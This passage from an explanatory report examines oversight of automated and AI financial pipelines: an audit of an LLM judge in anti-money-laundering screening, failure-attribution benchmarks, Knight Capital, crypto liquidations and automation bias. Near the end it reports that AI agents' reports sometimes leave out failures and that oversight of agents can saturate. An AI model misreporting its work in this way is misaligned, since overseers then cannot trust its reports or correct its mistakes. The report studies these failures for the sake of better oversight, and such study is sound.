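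This was partly due to the prompt, which told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. Under a neutral prompt that called the score an uncertain estimate, the larger models nearly stopped following it on the readable cases, but the small judge still flagged 48 percentage points more often at the high score than at the low one. On the real Bitcoin transactions, all four models tested followed the score every time under the pipeline's prompt. The researchers concede that this is not irrational, since the score came from a fairly good detector and the anonymous features gave the models nothing else to go on. But an analyst would probably mistake a justification that only restates the score for a second opinion, and so count the same evidence twice.

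In the full pipeline, the judge went from flagging nothing to flagging everything as the displayed score rose from 0.1 to 0.9. But the probability of a final flag changed by less than four percentage points, because the gate rejected almost all of the judge's flags and the wallet rule decided the rest. An end-to-end test would therefore barely have revealed the judge's dependence on the displayed score.

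The pipeline's citation check confirms that a quoted clause exists, but someone still has to read the clause to see whether it applies. The check removes any quotation that it cannot find in the retrieved documents, and in a sample of 160 assessments all 202 remaining citations matched the text. The researchers then gave each readable case clauses about a different kind of laundering and hid the score. The small judge still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% when it had the right clauses. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted one of them word for word as the basis for the verdict, and every quotation passed the check. The larger Llama model did this in 103 of 138 flags. Many of these flags were correct, since the facts did describe violations, but the legal basis was wrong.

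One failure was an ordinary configuration mistake. The first runs did not set a limit on how much text the judge could take in at once, so the server applied its own and cut longer prompts without reporting an error. The judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases when the limit was about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but returned one in every case when it was 32,000. The credits from the run with the lower limit still add up to a flag rate of about 58%, compared with 59% with the full prompt. A manager who monitored only the number of flags would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the judge usually returned no verdict.

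### Hiding the score from the judge

The researchers then tried a redesign that hid every score from the judge and ran the wallet rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the gate did not support a flag, the case went to a person. They tested both designs with two judges, and the table gives the share of runs in which a case would have reached a person:

| Judge and design | Licit (80 cases) | Illicit (8 cases) |
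|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, score visible | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 8B, score hidden | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, score visible | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen 14B, score hidden | 73% | 100% |

Without a score, Llama flagged every case, so its perfect result on illicit transactions is meaningless. Qwen, which did not flag every case, sent all eight illicit transactions to a person, but it also sent 73% of the licit ones instead of 57%. A bank that reviewed nearly three quarters of the licit cases reaching this stage would gain little from automating it.

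Hiding the score from Qwen did not make its decisions independent of the score either. Qwen flagged 72% of the high-scoring licit transactions and 37% of the low-scoring ones, although it could not see the scores. The investigator agent had seen them while gathering the evidence, and this changed how it worked. The researchers could often predict whether a score was high or low from traces such as how many wallets the agent looked up and whether it ran out of steps. A firm that wants an independent second opinion therefore has to hide the score before the investigation begins, even if that opinion comes from an analyst who reads a file that an agent prepared.

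### How far the audit carries

Eight illicit transactions are too few to measure how well either design catches crime. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The choice of model can matter a lot, as the readable cases show, so stronger models may well resist a wrong score better. The researchers wrote the readable cases themselves, and no compliance officers reviewed them. In 17 of 154 investigations, one of the agent's tools returned information derived from the correct labels, but rerunning those investigations without that information changed only one result.

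The researchers repeated part of the work on simulated bank transfers. A similar rule produced 6 of the 7 flags on 20 laundering cases, by a thin margin. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Bitcoin, but the 94% figure still comes from one pipeline with a 0.90 threshold, so a bank should not assume that its own rules account for the same share. It has better reason to worry that the language model explaining a decision had little or no effect on it, since this was true in all three systems.

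A bank can run the same test on its own chain, even if some components belong to vendors, because the method replaces a component's output and does not require access to its inner workings. However, the bank must be able to rerun the later stages, which some vendors may not allow.

### Asking a model to read the log

An approach that takes fewer resources is to give a language model the log of a failed case and ask which stage was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, three experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that took that step. The experts needed about 84 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

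The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% expected from random guessing. A different method, which read the log one step at a time, was best at identifying the step, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% expected from random guessing.

Later results on the same benchmark are better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that maps how information passed between steps, traces errors along that map, and asks a model which correction would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompting alone with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.

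| Approach | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Opus 5, prompted directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

The two rows may not cover the same logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long logs, so one log would change the result by almost four percentage points. Even so, the improvement since 2025 is large, and a model can now often suggest which agent to examine first. It still picks the wrong step in about two thirds of the long logs, which is too unreliable for a bank to record its answer as the cause of a decision. The benchmarks also contain only failures at general tasks such as web research, while a bank has to explain its correct decisions too.

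Better records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 220 failures that included the full input to every step with versions that kept only what each agent wrote. With the full record, a model identified the right agent in 66% of cases instead of 54%, and the right step in 30% instead of 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from suspect steps raised the step figure only to 33%. Rerunning helped more in the Bitcoin audit, probably because the system had three or four components and the audit could try every combination. In a long trace, a model has to choose which steps to test and may leave out the right one.

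The two benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. In the earlier example, an agent mistook the importer's six depositors for customers. Suppose a second agent, whose job was to check such claims, approved its summary. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent's mistake is the decisive error because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker because the case was still recoverable until the check failed. Both conventions are reasonable, but a bank should choose one before an incident, especially if different vendors supply the two agents.

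### What the case file must record

For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board's draft suggests documenting the reasoning at each autonomous decision point, the data and tools the agent used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. This is a good start, but the agent is only one stage, and its stated reasoning is an explanation. To reconstruct the hold on the €48,000, the reviewer needs a record of the whole chain:

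| Record | What it lets the reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Each stage's output, including "did not fire" and "no valid answer" | Whether the agent reached a verdict at all |
| A saved copy of each stage's exact input, with a warning if software cut any text | What the agent knew that afternoon, even if the company register has since changed |
| Versions of models, rules, thresholds, prompts and tools, with the settings for randomness | Whether a rerun uses the same chain |
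| Every tool call, with its request, result and any error | Whether the agent ever searched for the six depositors |
| The condition that set the disposition | Whether the new-payee rule was enough on its own |
| What the analyst saw and when, what she changed, and her reasons | Whether she examined the evidence or only the summary |

The bank should record inactive stages too. The Bitcoin pipeline stored the gate's result only when the gate fired, so for the other cases Chaughule and colleagues had to consider every result consistent with the record and report a range of possible responsibility. The bank should also write down each component's neutral output once for the whole chain, before anyone disputes a decision, because choosing a different neutral output can change how credit is divided among the components.

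Even with a complete record, a rerun may give a different result. When the researchers ran the same small Llama model on two machines, it gave the same flag in 97.5% of 479 paired calls. The reviewer should rerun a disputed case several times and note how often each outcome occurs.

Full records are also long and contain much personal data, so the bank has to restrict who can open them and decide how long to keep them. The condition that set the disposition belongs at the top of the file, ahead of the agent's summary, because a busy analyst may read no further. The senior reviewer can spend a day on reruns before she answers the importer's complaint, but the analyst who first received the alert had less time because a payment was waiting.

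## When does the system act faster than people can respond?

When an automated stage goes wrong, the damage continues until someone stops it. The firm's loss depends on how fast the damage grows and how long people need to end it:

loss before the stop = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to obtain authority + time to take effect)

The time to notice runs from the first wrong action until a person realises something is wrong, so an unread warning does not end it. Diagnosis means learning enough to know what to stop. Staff may then need permission from a manager, who may be asleep or may want to know how many customers the stop will affect. The stop takes effect only when engineers have switched off the software and cancelled whatever it has already sent.

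Suppose a faulty update at the invented bank lets thieves take €20,000 a minute. Staff notice after 10 minutes, need 35 to find the cause, 10 to reach the head of payments and 5 to restore the old version. The bank loses €1.2 million in that hour. An alarm after one minute would save only €180,000, or 15%, because the other 50 minutes stay the same. Letting the manager on duty pause outgoing payments before anyone knows the cause would save up to €900,000, though it would also delay honest customers' payments.

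Faults tend to take longer to diagnose when a system has more stages, because staff have more places to look. If checking one stage takes six minutes, and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, staff who check one stage at a time will take an average of 15 minutes to find it in a four-stage system and 27 minutes in an eight-stage system. These averages are optimistic because a fault in what passes between two stages may not be visible in either. If different teams or vendors run the stages, staff may also need permission from several people.

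The formula is exact only if the rate of loss stays constant and nobody makes the problem worse while trying to fix it, and neither was true at Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

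The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg, so an order carrying the flag would run the new function on an updated server but the broken Power Peg function on a server that Knight had missed.

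| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. |
| 8:01 | Early orders reached the router, and an internal system began sending staff emails that read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. |
| 9:30 | The market opened. The eighth server began sending orders without stopping, and senior staff saw large positions building up. |
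| After 9:30 | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | The orders stopped. |

The SEC does not give a time for the attempted repair, and the end time here is the market's opening time plus the 45 minutes the SEC reports. In those 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

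The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so noticing the problem took very little of that time. If noticing took two minutes, a perfect alarm at 9:30 would have saved about $20 million, or 4% of the loss. Disconnecting the router after five minutes, without a diagnosis, would have limited the loss to about $51 million at the same average rate.

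Knight probably lost money more slowly than average in the early minutes, so an early stop might have saved even more. The attempted repair increased the number of bad orders. If the repair came after 30 minutes and doubled the rate of loss, the last 15 minutes would account for half of the total. Knight also lost money by moving prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

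An earlier warning could have helped far more than a faster alarm at 9:30. The emails started 89 minutes before the harmful trading began, so someone who understood them could have prevented the entire loss. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Staff were slow to diagnose the problem partly because their monitoring tools did not help much. The positions appeared in an account that also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, fast enough to exceed the limit in under a second. A person watching the screen could not have acted in time to enforce the limit, but could still have prevented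 most of the loss.

Removing the new code was a reasonable guess because engineers often start by undoing the latest change. It failed because the problem was the missing update, not the new code. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The SEC's account does not separate the time spent on diagnosis from the time lost because nobody had clear authority to disconnect.

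The Knight case is good evidence of how slowly people respond to a fast system. However, Knight's router followed fixed instructions and used no AI model, so diagnosis would probably be harder in a chain whose stages are less predictable.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

Automated trading can also act faster than people can respond when the software mostly works as intended. On 10 and 11 October 2025, crypto exchanges automatically closed an estimated $19 billion of traders' positions. Many traders held perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let them bet on a coin's price without owning the coin. Some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the trader's deposit (Chitra, 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). At that level, a 0.8% price move against the trader can wipe out the deposit.

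Chitra uses a less extreme example to explain how one trader's loss can lead an exchange to close someone else's profitable position:

1. A trader deposits $1,000 as collateral, known as margin, and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit.
2. As the price falls, the trader has to add collateral or reduce the position. A traditional broker may make a margin call and give the customer some hours to pay, but an exchange's software does not wait. It closes the position after a 9% fall, which is called liquidation.
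3. If the price drops so quickly that the software can only sell at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200. The trader has only $1,000, so the exchange covers the other $200 from an insurance fund.
4. If many such losses exhaust the fund, the software closes the positions of profitable traders who bet the other way. This is called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank these traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of the position relative to the trader's own money) and start at the top.

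No person approves any of these steps. The forced sales can also push the price down further, which brings other traders to the point of liquidation.

The October sell-off began when President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell by over 12% within hours and some smaller coins by 40% to 60%, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026). ESMA reports that the liquidations affected 1.6 million traders and were the largest in crypto history. It considers the $19 billion estimate of their value probably too low, and some analysts suggest $30 billion to $40 billion. These dollar figures count the value of the closed positions, so traders' own losses were smaller.

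Researchers know most about Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) dates the start of the cascade there to 20:50 UTC, at the end of the steepest hour of the fall, and finds that 88% of the forced selling after that came within 30 minutes. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions. Auto-deleveraging ran from 21:16 to 21:27, so the whole sequence took less time than Knight's failure.

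The timing is less clear elsewhere. Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), had to infer intraday liquidations at Binance, the largest exchange, from changes in open positions and trading.

ESMA describes slowdowns and outages at major exchanges that kept some users from closing or hedging their positions as prices fell. Those users' actions could not take effect until the outage ended, however quickly they had noticed the fall and decided what to do.

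Disconnecting Knight's router would have stopped the bad orders, but a crypto exchange manager who paused liquidations would have left losing positions open, and if prices kept falling, the exchange might have owed more than it could pay. Crypto trades around the clock without the automatic halts common in other markets, as FTI Consulting notes in *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*. The manager would therefore have had to decide within minutes whether a pause would reduce the total loss or only shift it to someone else.

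A bad input from an earlier stage seems to have added to the selling on Binance. Its software valued traders' collateral at Binance's own prices instead of those on other exchanges. USDe, a token designed to stay near one dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance, so the software cut the value of collateral held in USDe. ESMA reports that this triggered forced liquidations, and that attackers seemingly exploited the pricing method. The liquidation software could follow its rules and still close positions that would have stayed open at other exchanges' prices, much as TD Bank's monitoring rules missed wires with the wrong country code. Binance later paid $283 million in compensation.

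### What researchers have said about the design

ESMA calls the crash a chain reaction, but Garcia Seuma doubts that forced selling fed on itself very much within Hyperliquid. He estimates λ, the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. The total is then:

total forced selling = initial forced selling ÷ (1 − λ)

As λ approaches 1, the total grows without limit. On Hyperliquid, $644 million of forced sales reached the market in the first half hour and $733 million over the whole cascade. That gives a λ of about 0.12, so every $100 of forced selling led to only about $12 more. One reason is that a reserve run by the exchange took over 63% of the positions the software force-sold, which kept them off the market.

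This is a single-author preprint about one exchange. Forced sales on Hyperliquid may have lowered prices on other exchanges and caused liquidations there, which the estimate would miss. But if Garcia Seuma is right, most of the selling came from positions that the initial price fall had already pushed past their limits. People could have reduced it by setting lower leverage limits before October, but they had little chance to reduce it once the price was falling.

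Other researchers have studied whose profitable positions an exchange should close. Chitra, who works at the crypto risk-modeling company Gauntlet, proves that no rule can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, protecting its future revenue and treating traders fairly. He estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. A follow-up paper, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026), treats the event as about 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging and replays the public data with rules that adjust from round to round. The best of these rules cut the excess to $3 million, but a replay cannot show how traders would have behaved under a different rule.

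*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a rule based on leverage alone for the simplest case, where each trader holds one kind of contract. The exchange would partly close the most leveraged positions until their leverage matched that of the next group, then reduce both groups together. Hyperliquid's software tended to close affected accounts completely, with little regard for leverage. On the October data, the recommended method left the exchange with a lower expected shortfall if prices moved again.

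The two groups disagree about what profitable traders lose. Chitra's model treats auto-deleveraging as taking part of their profits. Campbell and colleagues object that exchanges close positions, and that a trader whose position closes at a fair price keeps the profit made so far. They cite an analysis that found the closures on Hyperliquid turned out well for traders who had bet on falling prices, because the exchange closed many of their positions near the low. But a trader who held such a position to protect other investments would have lost that protection during a crash. The range of $45.0 million to $51.7 million is therefore a result of Chitra's model, not an established measure of harm.

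Both groups propose better automatic rules, and neither suggests that a person should approve the closures. That seems reasonable when only minutes are available, but it means people have to examine the rules before a crash.

### How much time each activity leaves

Most financial decisions allow more time than a crypto crash, though some payments allow less. The times below are approximate, except for the EU's ten-second limit.

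| Activity | Time before the action takes effect | Can a person approve each case first? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | A fraction of a second per order | No, but people can approve the software and its limits in advance |
| Card authorisation | A few seconds | Bank staff cannot, but the cardholder can sometimes confirm the purchase |
| EU instant payment | Ten seconds | Bank staff cannot, but the payer can respond to a warning before sending |
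| Ordinary bank transfer | Often hours | Yes, for the small share that becomes alerts |
| Money-laundering review | Days or weeks | Yes, for a report or account closure, but often not for the original payment |
| Business lending | Days or weeks | Yes, for every loan |

Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, the recipient's bank must make the money available or reject the transfer within ten seconds of receiving the order, according to the trade publication Payment Expert (2026). Banks in the euro area have had to accept instant payments since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. According to the ECB, banks in other EU countries must follow in 2027. The payment scheme no longer caps the amount of a transfer, and the service runs at all hours, including Sundays and public holidays, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*.

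The furniture importer could therefore order its €48,000 transfer as an instant payment at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The analyst's half-hour review would take 180 times as long as the rule allows. Unless the bank can lawfully delay the payment, its software must release or reject it.

This makes false alarms worse for honest customers, because software deciding alone may refuse a payment that an analyst's review would only have delayed. If all the transfers in the million-transfer example were instant, rejecting every one that screening marked would block 49,950 honest payments. Rejecting only those that triage kept would cut this to 4,995 but let 180 more criminal payments through. Investigators would have cleared many of those honest customers, but they have no time to take part.

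Some checks can happen outside the ten seconds. The regulation requires banks to screen their customers against sanctions lists at least once a day, according to PaySpace Magazine, so staff can examine a possible match before that customer orders a payment. Banks must also offer to check the recipient's name before the payer sends the money. If the name doesn't match, the payer is the last person who can easily stop the transfer. This is weak protection against a scam in which the victim expects an unfamiliar name.

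Two activities may leave equally little time for approval but differ in how much harm a late response can undo. Bank staff have no more time to approve a card payment than an instant payment, but a cardholder can often dispute a fraudulent purchase and get the money back. An instant payment is harder to recover because the recipient can move the money within seconds.

In money-laundering reviews and lending, the firm mostly chooses how much time is available. US banks generally have 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to report it, which leaves time to investigate and get a second opinion. A lender can wait for a person to approve a loan for as long as the borrower is willing to wait.

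### When agents speed up slow work

AI tools are shortening some of these slower processes. The Financial Stability Board notes that financial institutions report faster and more accurate identity checks in payments. At one bank, the assistant that drafts small-business credit proposals has sped up that work. Neither change removes human approval by itself. A lender could give the approver some of the time saved to check the figures more carefully, but competition may push it to promise customers a faster answer instead.

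The risk grows when an agent also carries out the decision. In its June draft, the Board warned that the risks of autonomous AI, including unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems, can "materialise at great speed" (Reuters, 2026). The warning is largely about what could happen, because banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for operations and risk management.

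Suppose a team of analysts closes 250 money-laundering alerts a day and, because of a mistake in a new instruction, starts treating deposits from private individuals as ordinary sales. If a quality check finds the mistake after two working days, the bank has to reopen up to 500 alerts. An agent that closes 250 alerts an hour, day and night, would close 12,000 in 48 hours. To limit the number to 500, staff would have to notice, diagnose and stop the mistake within two hours.

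Reopening an alert is easy, but some customers may have moved their money by then. A bank that replaces the team with the agent and keeps the same quality check therefore makes that check much weaker, even if the agent is as accurate as the analysts. Because the legal deadline for a report is measured in days, the bank could hold the agent's closures for a day and have analysts review a sample before they take effect, but an instant payment leaves no time for such a review.

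## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A bank can hold an agent's alert closures for a day so that analysts can review a sample, but the delay helps only if the analysts notice the agent's mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on how many other alerts are waiting.

### More alerts than hours

A hypothetical team has 20 analysts, each of whom can review 50 alerts in an eight-hour day, or one every 9.6 minutes. Together they can review 1,000 alerts a day. If 1,200 arrive every day, the team can either let the backlog grow by 200 a day or cut its review time to 8 minutes per alert.

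Which is worse depends on how much the analysts miss when they hurry. Suppose one alert in eight involves a crime, as in the million-transfer example, and the analysts recognise 85% of the criminal cases they open at their normal pace. They open about 125 of the 150 criminal cases that arrive each day and recognise about 106. At the faster pace they open all 150, so they recognise more cases in total if they catch over 71% of them.

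A backlog also does more harm as it ages. After 50 working days, 10,000 alerts are waiting, or two weeks' work for the whole team. By then, the money in the oldest cases has probably been moved elsewhere.

Much of the reviewers' work concerns honest customers. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a large online retailer in autumn 2019. The retailer's software automatically approved 82.1% of payments and rejected 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the payments with scores in between, and only 15% of those were fraudulent. The share may be quite different at a bank that looks for money laundering.

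An analyst who approved all of these payments without reading them would have been right 85% of the time but missed every fraud. Analysts can therefore easily become careless, and a manager who looks only at overall accuracy may not notice.

### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Even an analyst with enough time may accept a wrong conclusion because the system reached it first, a tendency called automation bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) reviews the research on this bias for the French data protection authority. In one experiment, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a recommendation from a model. The recommendations made little difference overall, but clinicians who saw a wrong one did worse than those who saw none.

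People may not be deferring to machines in particular. In another study Barot describes, doctors received diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it had. One possible reason is that the doctors saw the advice before they had formed an opinion. If so, a bank could ask the analyst to record her own view of the €48,000 transfer before seeing the score, though this would take extra time on every alert.

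Fear of blame can have the same effect. If an analyst clears an alert that scored 0.83 and the customer turns out to be a criminal, she has to explain why she disagreed with the model, whereas if she follows the model and is wrong, she can point to the score. Asking her to form her own opinion first does not remove that fear, but judging her by the evidence she had at the time might.

Warning staff about automation bias can go too far, because people also reject good advice. Barot cites forecasting experiments in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high. Familiarity with such systems does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. The clinicians who knew them better followed fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong.

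Fatigue is a different problem, because a tired analyst may know what to check and still stop checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly authorise an agent's next step and gradually stop paying attention to what they authorise. A tired analyst needs fewer cases, breaks or a turn at different work, because telling her to think more critically will not restore her attention at the end of a shift.

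Analysts can lose their investigative skills over months or years. If an agent always traces the money and searches the company register, experienced analysts get out of practice and new ones may never learn. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Breaks and warnings don't solve this problem, because a rested and sceptical analyst can still lack the skill to investigate.

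An analyst needs to practise on cases without the agent, which takes time. If each of the 20 analysts investigates five alerts a day unaided, and each of these takes twice as long as usual, an analyst completes 45 alerts a day instead of 50, and the team completes 100 fewer. A manager with a growing backlog will be tempted to cancel the practice, which would make the team more dependent on the agent.

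The experiments in this group come from medicine and forecasting, and much of the evidence on agents comes from software development, so the numbers do not apply to banks. Automation bias is also hard to prove in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving it requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and people may disagree about that. In hiring, for example, the developer of a tool and the employer that uses it may define fairness differently. In money-laundering reviews, the right answer often stays unknown.

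### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Fraud is easier to study because the true cardholder usually complains. Two research teams ran experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts, using real payments from the online retailer.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts payments that the retailer's fraud model had been unsure about, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts saw only the transaction data for 200 payments, the data and the model's risk score for another 200, and the data, score and an explanation for 900 more. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three common methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) each produced a third of the explanations.

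With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took about 60 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. With explanations, they were right between 57% and 60% of the time, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. In every condition, the analysts caught between 25% and 36% of the fraud.

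These results seem to support hiding the score, but the sample may have misled the analysts. They were used to a queue in which 15% of payments were fraudulent, and they approved roughly three quarters of a sample in which half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate and 500 payments in each condition. Analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also added two kinds of useless explanation to test whether an explanation's content mattered. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

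| What the analysts saw | Decisions that were right | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 seconds |
| Data, score and a useless explanation | 81–83% | 30–39% | about 10% | 56–62 seconds |

This time the score made the analysts faster and also more accurate, because they declined fewer honest shoppers. It did not help them catch more fraud, and they missed about half of it with or without the score. Real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and they performed about as well with the useless ones.

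The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They reported being sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They could tell real explanations from useless ones, which they rated much lower, but this did not change how well they decided. If a bank asked its analysts whether explanations help, they would probably say yes, but the bank would learn little about whether they catch more fraud.

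Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment an analyst escalated, and the score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of cases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts asked for help less often while still missing half of the fraud, so the faster pace is not purely a gain.

The analysts missed half of the fraud but probably still reduced the retailer's losses slightly. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated how much revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, including future business from honest shoppers. They assumed that an approved fraud costs three times the value of the payment, since it brings fees and penalties and encourages more fraud. The estimated loss was between 9% and 12% in every condition. On the same assumptions, approving every payment would lose about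 13% if fraudulent and honest payments were equally large. The estimate leaves out the analysts' wages.

Both experiments relied on three analysts at one retailer. In each, the analysts saw the score only after finishing the cases without it, so practice may explain part of the difference. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, employed most of the researchers on the first team and several on the second. That connection is unlikely to have biased the finding on explanations, because the finding was unfavorable. Other kinds of explanation might work better, and the analysts wanted more than a list of features.

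### Bank staff with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether professionals correct a model that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources, and reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

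The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks earlier. The first, which represented job performance, tested how many sums they could do in five minutes. In the second, which represented a loan, each applicant borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which became 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well.

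Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some had no AI support. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

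The generic model influenced the professionals despite the warning. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the generic model, they instead discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The fair model removed the gender bias, but their preferences about nationality still affected their choices.

The professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use a model's advice) rather than automation bias.

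That label fits how often people rejected the advice, about 45% of the time, but the advice still changed the direction of their gender bias, and they absorbed some of the model's. A bank would probably regard staff who overrode a model that often as independent reviewers, but a high override rate is weak evidence that reviewers are correcting the right mistakes.

The lending task was a game, so the results do not measure how a bank treats real borrowers. The researchers also deliberately limited the model to facts that the professionals could see, and the professionals had no additional information. In later interviews, 13 participants raised points that may matter more in a real bank. They said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions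 had been right.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported similar problems in 2019, in an experiment on whether to release defendants before trial. As Barot describes it, participants read about a defendant, saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending, and gave their own estimate. They did worse than the algorithm alone and could not judge its accuracy or their own. Their biases against some defendants added to the algorithm's. Green and Chen also studied loan decisions, but their participants were members of the public rather than underwriters. Their work shaped the debate on oversight, though the newer experiment is closer to banking because about 700 of its participants worked in the industry.

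### Supervising agents

In these experiments, people reviewed a single score or grade. An analyst who supervises an agent has to check a plan, a series of searches and a written argument, any of which could contain an error. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work is harder and that people gradually get worse at it, because the agent takes over the tasks that keep their skills in practice.

Part of their evidence comes from experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. These developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. An analyst reviewing the furniture importer could similarly see "check the six depositors" in the agent's plan and assume that it checked them. Agents' reports also sometimes leave out failures.

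Volume also makes supervision harder. The agent in the earlier example closes 250 alerts an hour, while an analyst who spends 9.6 minutes on each can review about six. Reviewing everything the agent closes would take 40 analysts working whenever it works. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the failures that multi-agent systems can produce.

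Weak supervision may also affect the next version of the agent. Developers commonly train models on people's responses, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can create a feedback loop. If tired analysts approve thin investigations and the developer treats approval as a sign of quality, training will encourage more thin investigations.

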